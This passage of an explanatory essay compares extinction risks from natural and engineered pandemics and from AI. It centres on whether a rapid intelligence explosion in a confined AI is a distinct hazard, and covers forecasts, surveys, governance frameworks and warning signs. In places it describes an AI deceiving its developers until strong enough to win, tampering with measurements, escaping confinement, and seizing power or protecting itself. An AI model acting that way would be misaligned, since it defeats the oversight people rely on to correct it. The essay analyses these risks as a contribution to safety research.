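| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
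| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would have given humans a 10% chance of surviving this long, but that doesn't mean there is a 10% chance the rate is that high.

Evidence from other species is consistent with the ceiling on the extinction rate for modern humans. The highest of several estimates for mammals is well below it, at 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions happen about every 17,000 years by one estimate, but this is compatible with a low extinction rate because most of them probably don't threaten extinction. People in South Africa lived through the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past two million years.

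### What survivors can learn from surviving

Tegmark and Bostrom argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that humanity's survival so far is poor evidence that extinction is unlikely. Observers will always find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the world is, because otherwise they would not exist.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this makes by adding a second event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years and typically needs a million years to develop science. The few species that develop science before dying out will nearly all have done so unusually fast, after about 1,000 years. Their scientists would look back on a much shorter history than human scientists do. In this model, the correction raises the limit from 1 in 87,000 to at most 1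 in 53,000.

The correction becomes severe only if science takes an almost fixed time to develop, so that no species could develop it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the objection is fundamentally mistaken. The objection treats survival like the catch from a net with six-inch holes, which contains no small fish whether or not the pond does. Thomas answers that it matters why the net has those holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the existence of a human generation this late is evidence that the extinction rate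 is low, because a high rate would probably have prevented it.

### Where the record stops applying

The limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, doubts that natural pathogens are among them. For most of the past 200,000 years, a lethal disease might have killed one isolated group and left no archaeological trace. The same disease could now spread around the world by air travel. Baum concludes that the record is consistent with even a high present risk of extinction from a natural pandemic.

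Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that for natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as their loosest limit allows, or 870 times as dangerous as their strictest. Air travel and crowded cities raise the risk, but medicine lowers it. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that epidemics after European colonisation killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas. Some people survived despite having no immunity to the new diseases, which suggests that even a very severe epidemic might not cause extinction.

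For engineered organisms, the formula sets only a weak limit on the risk, because genetic engineering is only about fifty years old. Humanity would have had at least a 10% chance of surviving those fifty years at any rate up to 4.6% a year. Nobody believes the risk is that high, but the record cannot rule it out. For an intelligence explosion in a boxed AI, *T* is zero because none has ever started. Since e^0 is 1 whatever the value of *μ*, the record cannot rule out any rate.

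### Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-wrote the survival study, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put it at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 6 from all causes combined. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) discuss these estimates with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

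The figure for natural pandemics is close to the maximum the survival record allows, which is 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. The other two figures are judgements. For AI, Ord started from a roughly even chance that machines will outperform people at almost every task within the century, so his 1 in 10 implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if that happens. The 1 in 10 covers any catastrophe caused by unaligned AI, whether the takeoff is fast or slow and whether or not the AI is confined.

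Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise, and said that each could easily be three times too high or low. That would put the risk from AI between 3% and 30% and the risk from engineered pandemics between 1% and 10%. These ranges overlap, so the table is only weak evidence that AI is the greater danger. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that people will anchor on the numbers anyway.

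Critics have particularly questioned the figure for engineered pandemics. They include Thorstad, who also doubts that AI will improve explosively. One way to test the figure is to build an estimate from smaller parts, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They began with an earlier finding that accidents in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of starting a global pandemic each year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research happens in the United States, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

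That is the chance of a pandemic, and extinction would be much less likely. If one such pandemic in 10,000 killed everyone (an illustrative figure), the extinction risk over a century would be at most 0.008%, about 400 times lower than Ord's estimate. His estimate also covers weapons programmes and permanent disasters short of extinction, but these would have to account for nearly all of it to explain the difference.

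Even a much lower figure might justify strong precautions. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that the figure's size still matters, because Ord's main thesis is that humanity is passing through a short period of exceptionally high risk.

In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord described how the risks had changed since he wrote the book. He thought the risk from climate change was falling and the risk of nuclear war had risen. COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but had also sped up vaccine development, and the public had become much more aware of the dangers of AI.

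### The persuasion tournament

The largest attempt to improve on one person's judgement is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-run predictions. Participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with prizes to encourage accuracy. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

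According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and reach a consensus, but the groups did not reach one. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports that the two groups' forecasts barely moved closer together and that they disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction by AI, compared with 2.1% and 0.38% among superforecasters.

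The organisers asked about engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey because they worried that open discussion could spread dangerous information. The biosecurity experts' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen was about 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. The table compares the superforecasters with Ord and with participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* also discusses the participants' answers.

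| Estimate | AI | Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Oxford conference, extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The hazards are in the same order in all three rows, though the figures for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of more than 300. The agreement on order is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because later forecasters could read the earlier ones.

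The superforecasters' answers also give a rough estimate of *e*, the endgame stage of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, which is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives roughly 18% for AI, but only about 1% for engineered pathogens, which the superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe. This method is crude, since the two medians may come from different people. Still, even forecasters who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe would be much more likely to end in extinction than one caused by an engineered pathogen.

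### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. According to *Extinction of the human species*, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, thought there was at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

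Survey respondents who were asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances in general gave a median probability of 5%. Different respondents, asked about the same outcome from people failing to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more probable. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. A survey that described an intelligence explosion in a basement might inflate the answers in the same way.

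In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk. They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting AIs to protect themselves.

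None of these surveys separately measures the risk of a fast takeoff in a boxed AI. Respondents who expect a gradual loss of control, a war fought with AI weapons or a sudden intelligence explosion in one laboratory may all give the same percentage. AI Impacts came closer in 2022, when it asked respondents to assume that machines had reached human level and estimate the chance that they would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years. The median answer was 10%. However, two years is much longer than a fast takeoff, and the question did not cover confinement.

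### From AI in general to an AI in a box

In 2021, Carlsmith divided his argument about existential risk from power-seeking AI into six premises and assigned each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplied together, these give about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. None of the premises specifies a fast takeoff, so an estimate of the risk from rapidly self-improving AI has to add that premise.

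The following inputs are purely illustrative:

- There is an 80% chance that AI becomes able to do nearly all AI research this century.
- If it does, there is a probability *f* that an intelligence explosion takes place within weeks or months while the AI is still confined. Otherwise, progress is slow enough for outsiders to follow.
- In either case, there is a 30% chance that the resulting AI seeks power over people.
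- If it does, people permanently lose control 70% of the time after a fast explosion, but only 10% of the time after slow progress.

The risk from a boxed AI is then 0.8 × *f* × 0.3 × 0.7, and the risk from slow progress is 0.8 × (1 − *f*) × 0.3 × 0.1.

| *f* | Risk from a boxed AI | Total risk from AI | Boxed AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 44% |
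| 50% | 8.4% | 9.6% | 88% |

The risk from a boxed AI is proportional to *f*, but the total risk rises much more slowly as *f* increases because slow progress is also dangerous. If a survey asks only for the total, a respondent's answer is therefore compatible with almost any opinion about the basement scenario. Suppose someone sets *f* at 1% but expects people to lose control 40% of the time after slow progress. Their total is 9.7%, nearly the same as in the last row, but less than 2% of that total comes from a boxed AI.

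The ranking against engineered pathogens is equally sensitive. With the inputs above, the risk from a boxed AI exceeds Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics only if *f* is above about 20%, but it exceeds the superforecasters' 0.01% if *f* is above about 0.06%. Any claim that one of these hazards is more likely than the other therefore depends on a pathogen estimate as well as an opinion about takeoff speed.

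There is little evidence for choosing a value of *f*. Estimates of the returns to software research fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration, and even returns above the threshold need not produce an explosion within weeks. *f* must also account for the chance that the AI stays confined throughout. If a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and half of fast takeoffs would happen entirely in confinement, *f* is 10%.

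People who multiply the probabilities of successive steps often forget that each one is conditional on the earlier steps, as in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula. Splitting a story into many steps can also make the estimate too low. Someone who cautiously gives each of ten steps a 70% chance will get less than 3%, even if several of the steps are in fact nearly certain or the same disaster could happen in other ways.

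### Objections to the estimates

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, which is impossible with extinction, so the tournament included people who had already proved accurate on questions with known outcomes. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked some of the tournament's short-run forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. But the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the results do not establish which group is right about 2100.

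Another objection is that the respondents select themselves. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably thought such catastrophes likely before they arrived. Grace and colleagues partly avoided this problem by inviting researchers based on their publications, and the median estimate was still at least 5%. However, only about 15% replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to do so. Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, which could be because learning the arguments makes people worry or because people who already worry read more about them.

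*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that nobody can list the harms that need probabilities. Regulators assessing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and need to find out only how often the drug causes it. Analysts of advanced AI face harms that nobody has observed, including some that nobody has imagined.

Carpenter and colleagues propose having one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, given the date, time and wind. Carpenter and colleagues argue that repeating the process would gradually identify events no one had imagined, and could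 also temper excessive pessimism by forcing people to spell out how a disaster would happen.

Underwriters would have less information about a confined AI than about a dirty bomb, since they know how explosives and caesium behave. They could still price a more specific event than "AI causes extinction", but the scenario would have to state the AI's abilities at the start and end of the takeoff, how many weeks the takeoff lasted, which connections the developers had left open, and the steps by which people lost control.

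## Whether a sudden intelligence explosion is a distinct hazard

An underwriter pricing a takeover by a confined AI would have to decide whether it resembles a hazard insurers already know, such as an epidemic. Scholars of catastrophe have no agreed test for whether a hazard is distinct, but Kasirzadeh (2024) comes close to supplying one in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She separates two kinds of AI risk by the causal pathways that lead to disaster, and argues that they need different monitoring and governance. Her reasoning can be generalised into three tests: a distinct hazard has its own causal mechanism, has its own warning signs, and needs different precautions.

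Whether a sudden intelligence explosion is a distinct hazard depends on what it is compared with. It might differ greatly from a virus but very little from slower ways of losing control to AI.

### A mechanism that no organism has

Epidemics and invasions grow by adding individuals, though those individuals can also get better at spreading. In 2006 the biologist Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that cane toads at the front of the Australian invasion had evolved longer legs. The front advanced about 10 kilometres a year in the 1940s to 1960s and more than 50 by 2006. This acceleration took decades, and having longer legs did not help the toads evolve even longer ones. In an intelligence explosion, by contrast, each gain in ability would speed up the search for the next.

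Kasirzadeh points out that natural systems have balancing mechanisms. For example, predators starve when they have eaten most of their prey. A superintelligence that took over more computers would become more capable, which would help it take over still more and make it harder to stop. Her description fits an AI that has already reached the outside world. A boxed AI has a fixed stock of chips, which is a kind of balancing mechanism. Most self-improvement loops so far also level off quickly, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper. Self-reinforcing growth of this kind is therefore a distinct hazard in theory, but nobody has observed it.

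Bostrom calls the feared result a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for one actor to impose its will on the rest of the world. In *Superintelligence* he argues that a fast takeoff makes such a lead more likely, because the leading project could complete its takeoff before its nearest rival begins one. If the rival is six months behind and a takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader has a superintelligence for more than five months before the rival's takeoff begins. With the same six-month gap, three-year takeoffs would overlap for two and a half years, and each project could copy or sabotage the other during that time.

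A large lead is not always decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had moral and political reasons to hold back. An AI might not share those reasons, but it would still have to turn its intelligence into control over factories, armies or governments.

Boudry, who doubts that AI is evolving dangerously, also thinks that speed is crucial. He accepts that an AI reproducing in the wild would probably be very hard to stamp out, but he expects defenders to contain it as they have contained computer viruses, by responding long before it has spread everywhere. He thinks feral AI could become an existential risk only in a fast takeoff, in which a rogue AI with a slight advantage improves so quickly that it wins permanently before anyone can respond.

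This concession makes Boudry's reassurance depend on how fast the AI improves. Suppose defenders need ten days to counter each new method of attack. An AI that invents a method every twenty days leaves them exposed half the time. One that invents a method every day always has about ten that still work, and that number keeps growing if the AI keeps getting faster.

Boudry finds a fast takeoff very implausible, again because parasites and predators rarely wipe out their victims. But this pattern comes from species whose abilities change over many generations, so it is weak evidence about whether software can improve itself in weeks. Estimates of the returns to software research are more relevant, and they fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. If Boudry is wrong about takeoff speed, he would have to give up his conclusion about existential risk even if he is right about everything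 else.

### Catastrophe without an explosion

Kasirzadeh calls the sudden kind of AI risk *decisive* and the slower kind *accumulative*. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which none of the AI systems has to be superintelligent. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance is nearly universal. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments absorbed in their own crises cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

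One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 demonstrated. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not show that the survivors could never rebuild, which would make the collapse existential.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs neither a sudden jump in ability nor an AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments also need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI took over all this work, people would lose much of their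 influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them.

At first, people might get richer while losing control of what the economy produces. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities. Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

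Both accounts weaken the claim that an intelligence explosion is the only AI catastrophe worth preparing for, but neither rules out that it has a distinct mechanism. Kasirzadeh herself contrasts a single superintelligence that can reach nearly everything with many ordinary systems that each damage particular sectors.

Someone more worried about a fast takeoff can answer that a slow decline gives people time to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out feedback that would hold it back, such as organised opposition. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that people would have to resist through governments, markets and culture, and that AI would be weakening their influence over all of these at once. Their argument is less convincing for the early stages,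 when people still hold most of the power and can see jobs disappearing.

Jedlička adds that society could suffer a sudden break just because people expected superintelligence to arrive soon. He calls this a *social singularity*. A healthy bank can fail in a similar way if its customers all withdraw their money because they believe it is about to fail. If a government believed that a rival country's laboratory was weeks away from superintelligence, it might attack the laboratory, and the resulting war could be catastrophic even if the belief was false.

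The fast and slow routes could also overlap. A company that lets AI make more and more of its research decisions is undergoing gradual disempowerment on a small scale, and recursive self-improvement would probably begin the same way. By the time progress accelerated, few of the company's staff might understand the research well enough to stop it.

### Normal technology and lower thresholds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast-takeoff scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight Columbia essay. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the even slower process of adopting them. Factories took about four decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, "There is no capability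 threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

The argument that slow adoption would limit AI's effects is strong for AI that people have to choose to use. A hospital, for example, may take years to approve a diagnostic system, however good it is. The argument is weaker for an AI that acts without permission, since an escaped AI would not have to wait for customers. It would still partly apply, because such an AI would face slow physical work, such as building factories.

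The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but thinks this does not make AI a normal technology. Another critic, in *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, reads Narayanan as expecting steady progress over the next few decades towards systems that could replace people in much of what they do, and thinks "normal" is the wrong word for that. If this reading is right, Narayanan and Bostrom disagree more about whether the last stage of progress will take decades or weeks than about how capable AI will eventually become.

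Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect evolvable AI to become dangerous before it reaches human level. They call artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) an "arbitrary threshold", and think the point at which AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity may matter more. Boudry disagrees with them about much else, but in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he agrees that the debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper, similarly argues that robots that reproduce and evolve could do serious harm with only the intelligence of an animal, because they have bodies, and that large numbers of them might cooperate as ants and wasps do.

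If they are right, evolving AI is another hazard to prepare for, and Rana and Singh support treating it as a distinct class of risk. Evolving AI resembles an invasive species much more than an intelligence explosion does, because it involves reproduction, inheritance and selection. It might also arrive earlier, and a limited outbreak could teach people something about controlling AI before a more capable system appeared. But Müller and colleagues warn against confident predictions about timing, partly because self-accelerating feedback could quickly bring the danger closer.

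### Warning signs

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no event before the arrival of artificial general intelligence would convince everyone that it was close. He noted that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. People may also wait for someone else to react even when there are signs of danger. In an experiment Yudkowsky described, smoke seeped into a waiting room. Three-quarters of people who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did when two actors beside them ignored it.

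An AI might also hide the signs on purpose by behaving well until it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*. A virus can also spread unnoticed, but it can't recognize that doctors are testing for it and change its behavior in response.

Other signs would be hard for an AI to hide. If each doubling of its software efficiency took less time than the last, its developers could measure the acceleration. The table shows what monthly reviews would find if the first doubling took 30 days and each later one took 20% less time than the one before.

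| Day of review | Completed doublings | Efficiency compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 2 times |
| 60 | 2 | 4 times |
| 90 | 4 | 16 times |
| 120 | 7 | 128 times |

The formula breaks down on day 150, when it reaches infinity. A company that held reviews every three months would get only one before then, on day 90. Frequent measurement could give some warning, provided managers acted on the first signs of acceleration and the AI had not interfered with the measurements.

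The warning signs of an intelligence explosion are largely different from those of epidemics and slower AI risks. Health officials watch for clusters of illness and test sewage for viruses. The American BioWatch programme samples city air for biological weapons, though it has had many false alarms from harmless natural microbes. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. All of these signs might look normal on the day an intelligence explosion began inside one company, and the only early evidence could be in that company's own records.

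### Precautions without a second attempt

Engineers usually make dangerous machines safe by learning from failures. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this method cannot work for an AI able to kill everyone, because people would have to get its goals right the first time it mattered. They could practise on weaker systems, but the lessons might not carry over. Microbiologists have so far been lucky enough to be able to learn from accidents. After SARS infected laboratory workers in 2003 and 2004, health officials stopped each outbreak and laboratories could correct their procedures.

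The lack of a second attempt separates an intelligence explosion from most biological hazards, but not from all of them. If mirror bacteria turned out to be as dangerous as some scientists fear, one release might be irreversible.

Kasirzadeh thinks decisive AI risks need centralised controls like those against the spread of nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI and coordinated emergency responses. For accumulative risks she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share information, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system. Chin likewise expects most work on gradual loss of control to happen after companies release their systems, through managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs.

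Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI ownership of assets, taxes on AI revenue and human oversight of critical decisions. They consider such measures mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get round a rule the more profit it costs them. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Getting every AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough, because people could still lose their influence even if each system worked as intended. If a boxed AI did what its designers intended, most of the danger of a takeover would be gone, though its owners could still misuse it.

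Precautions against one of these risks can make another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they think drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For instance, restricting advanced AI to a few companies could concentrate power and leave other organisations with weaker defences.

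Suppose strict central control would cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 25% in a fast takeoff, but raise it from 5% to 8% if progress was slow. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, central control reduces the overall risk when

25*p* > 3(1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above about 11%. At *p* = 20% it lowers the overall risk by 2.6 percentage points, and at *p* = 5% it raises it by 1.6 points. A few measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, are useful whether progress is fast or slow.

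### When AI helps people to make a pathogen

AI and biological risk overlap where people use AI to create a biological weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews early evidence on whether language models might help people find information and plan an attack, and whether specialised biological tools might help them design more dangerous organisms. In two experiments, with 45 and 100 participants, people who had a language model and the internet did not do significantly better than people with only the internet. Peppin and colleagues also stressed that information is only an early step, since an attacker still has to make a live organism, test it and release it. They concluded that the AI of the time posed no immediate risk.

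Those experiments used models that are now old, and the participants never had to work in a laboratory. A randomised trial published in February 2026 put novices in a laboratory. Access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly increase the share who completed the core tasks, although it may have helped with some steps. The trial is good evidence that access to those models did not make beginners competent virologists, but weaker evidence about later models or people with training. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its strongest model at the time, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

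The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists. Participants thought AI could both lower the barriers for beginners and raise the limit of what experts can do. One complained that the research influencing policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Participants favoured several layers of defence, including safeguards in AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and preparations for an outbreak.

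None of this requires an intelligence explosion. A terrorist could use an ordinary language model that stayed under its developer's control and had no goals of its own. But an intelligence explosion could increase the danger even if the AI never escaped, because its owners could ask it to design a pathogen. A rogue AI might also use a pathogen itself, as in Chin's scenario.

The two risks therefore can't simply be added. If *A* is a catastrophe caused by AI and *B* is one caused by an engineered pathogen, then

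P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*)

Suppose *A* has a probability of 10% and *B* a probability of 3%, and there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the release of an engineered pathogen. The total is 12%, because adding the two probabilities counts that catastrophe twice. The size of the overlap depends on what counts as "caused by AI". One analyst might include every attack in which a language model helped, while another might include only those that an AI chose to carry out. Kasirzadeh lists AI-assisted bioterrorism among the harms that accumulate, so the same attack could also appear in an estimate of accumulative risk.

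Because the two risks overlap, a precaution against one can also reduce the other. Checks on DNA orders, for example, might stop a terrorist, a rogue AI, or a person following a boxed AI's instructions. Counting only the reduction in biological risk would undervalue these checks.

### How institutions classify the risk

The leading developers treat automated AI research and biological weapons as separate dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has one category for biological and chemical capabilities and another for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, and the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of full automation would be several months in which each generation of improvement came five times as fast as in 2024,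 taking about four weeks in OpenAI's example.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has separate thresholds for AI that substantially accelerates AI research and for AI that can automate it. Anthropic likewise assesses automated research separately from chemical and biological weapons. None of these companies has a special category for an intelligence explosion in confinement, but their thresholds can apply to a model that has never left the company.

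Official documents more often classify risks by the harm they cause. The European Union's code of practice lists four main systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It includes automated AI research only as one of the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess these risks. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 puts biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

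California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve an AI helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An AI that became far more capable but stayed confined would not count as an incident, but the law requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

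Classifying by harm works well for pathogens, because a regulator can recognise a dangerous microbe before it causes an outbreak. With a fast-improving AI, the gain in ability may be the last event that people can reverse, so the developers' approach of setting ability thresholds suits this hazard better. Its weakness is that the developers choose the thresholds and largely judge for themselves whether a model has reached them.

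In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and seeking global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

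Amodei's proposals make sense only if progress is dangerously fast but still slow enough to control. Companies would need time to agree on how to measure progress, and governments would need longer to negotiate an agreement and check that others were keeping it. Evaluators inside a company could react sooner, since they might see an unreleased model speeding up its own development. But they couldn't help if the explosion took place over a weekend, or in a secret project they had no access to.
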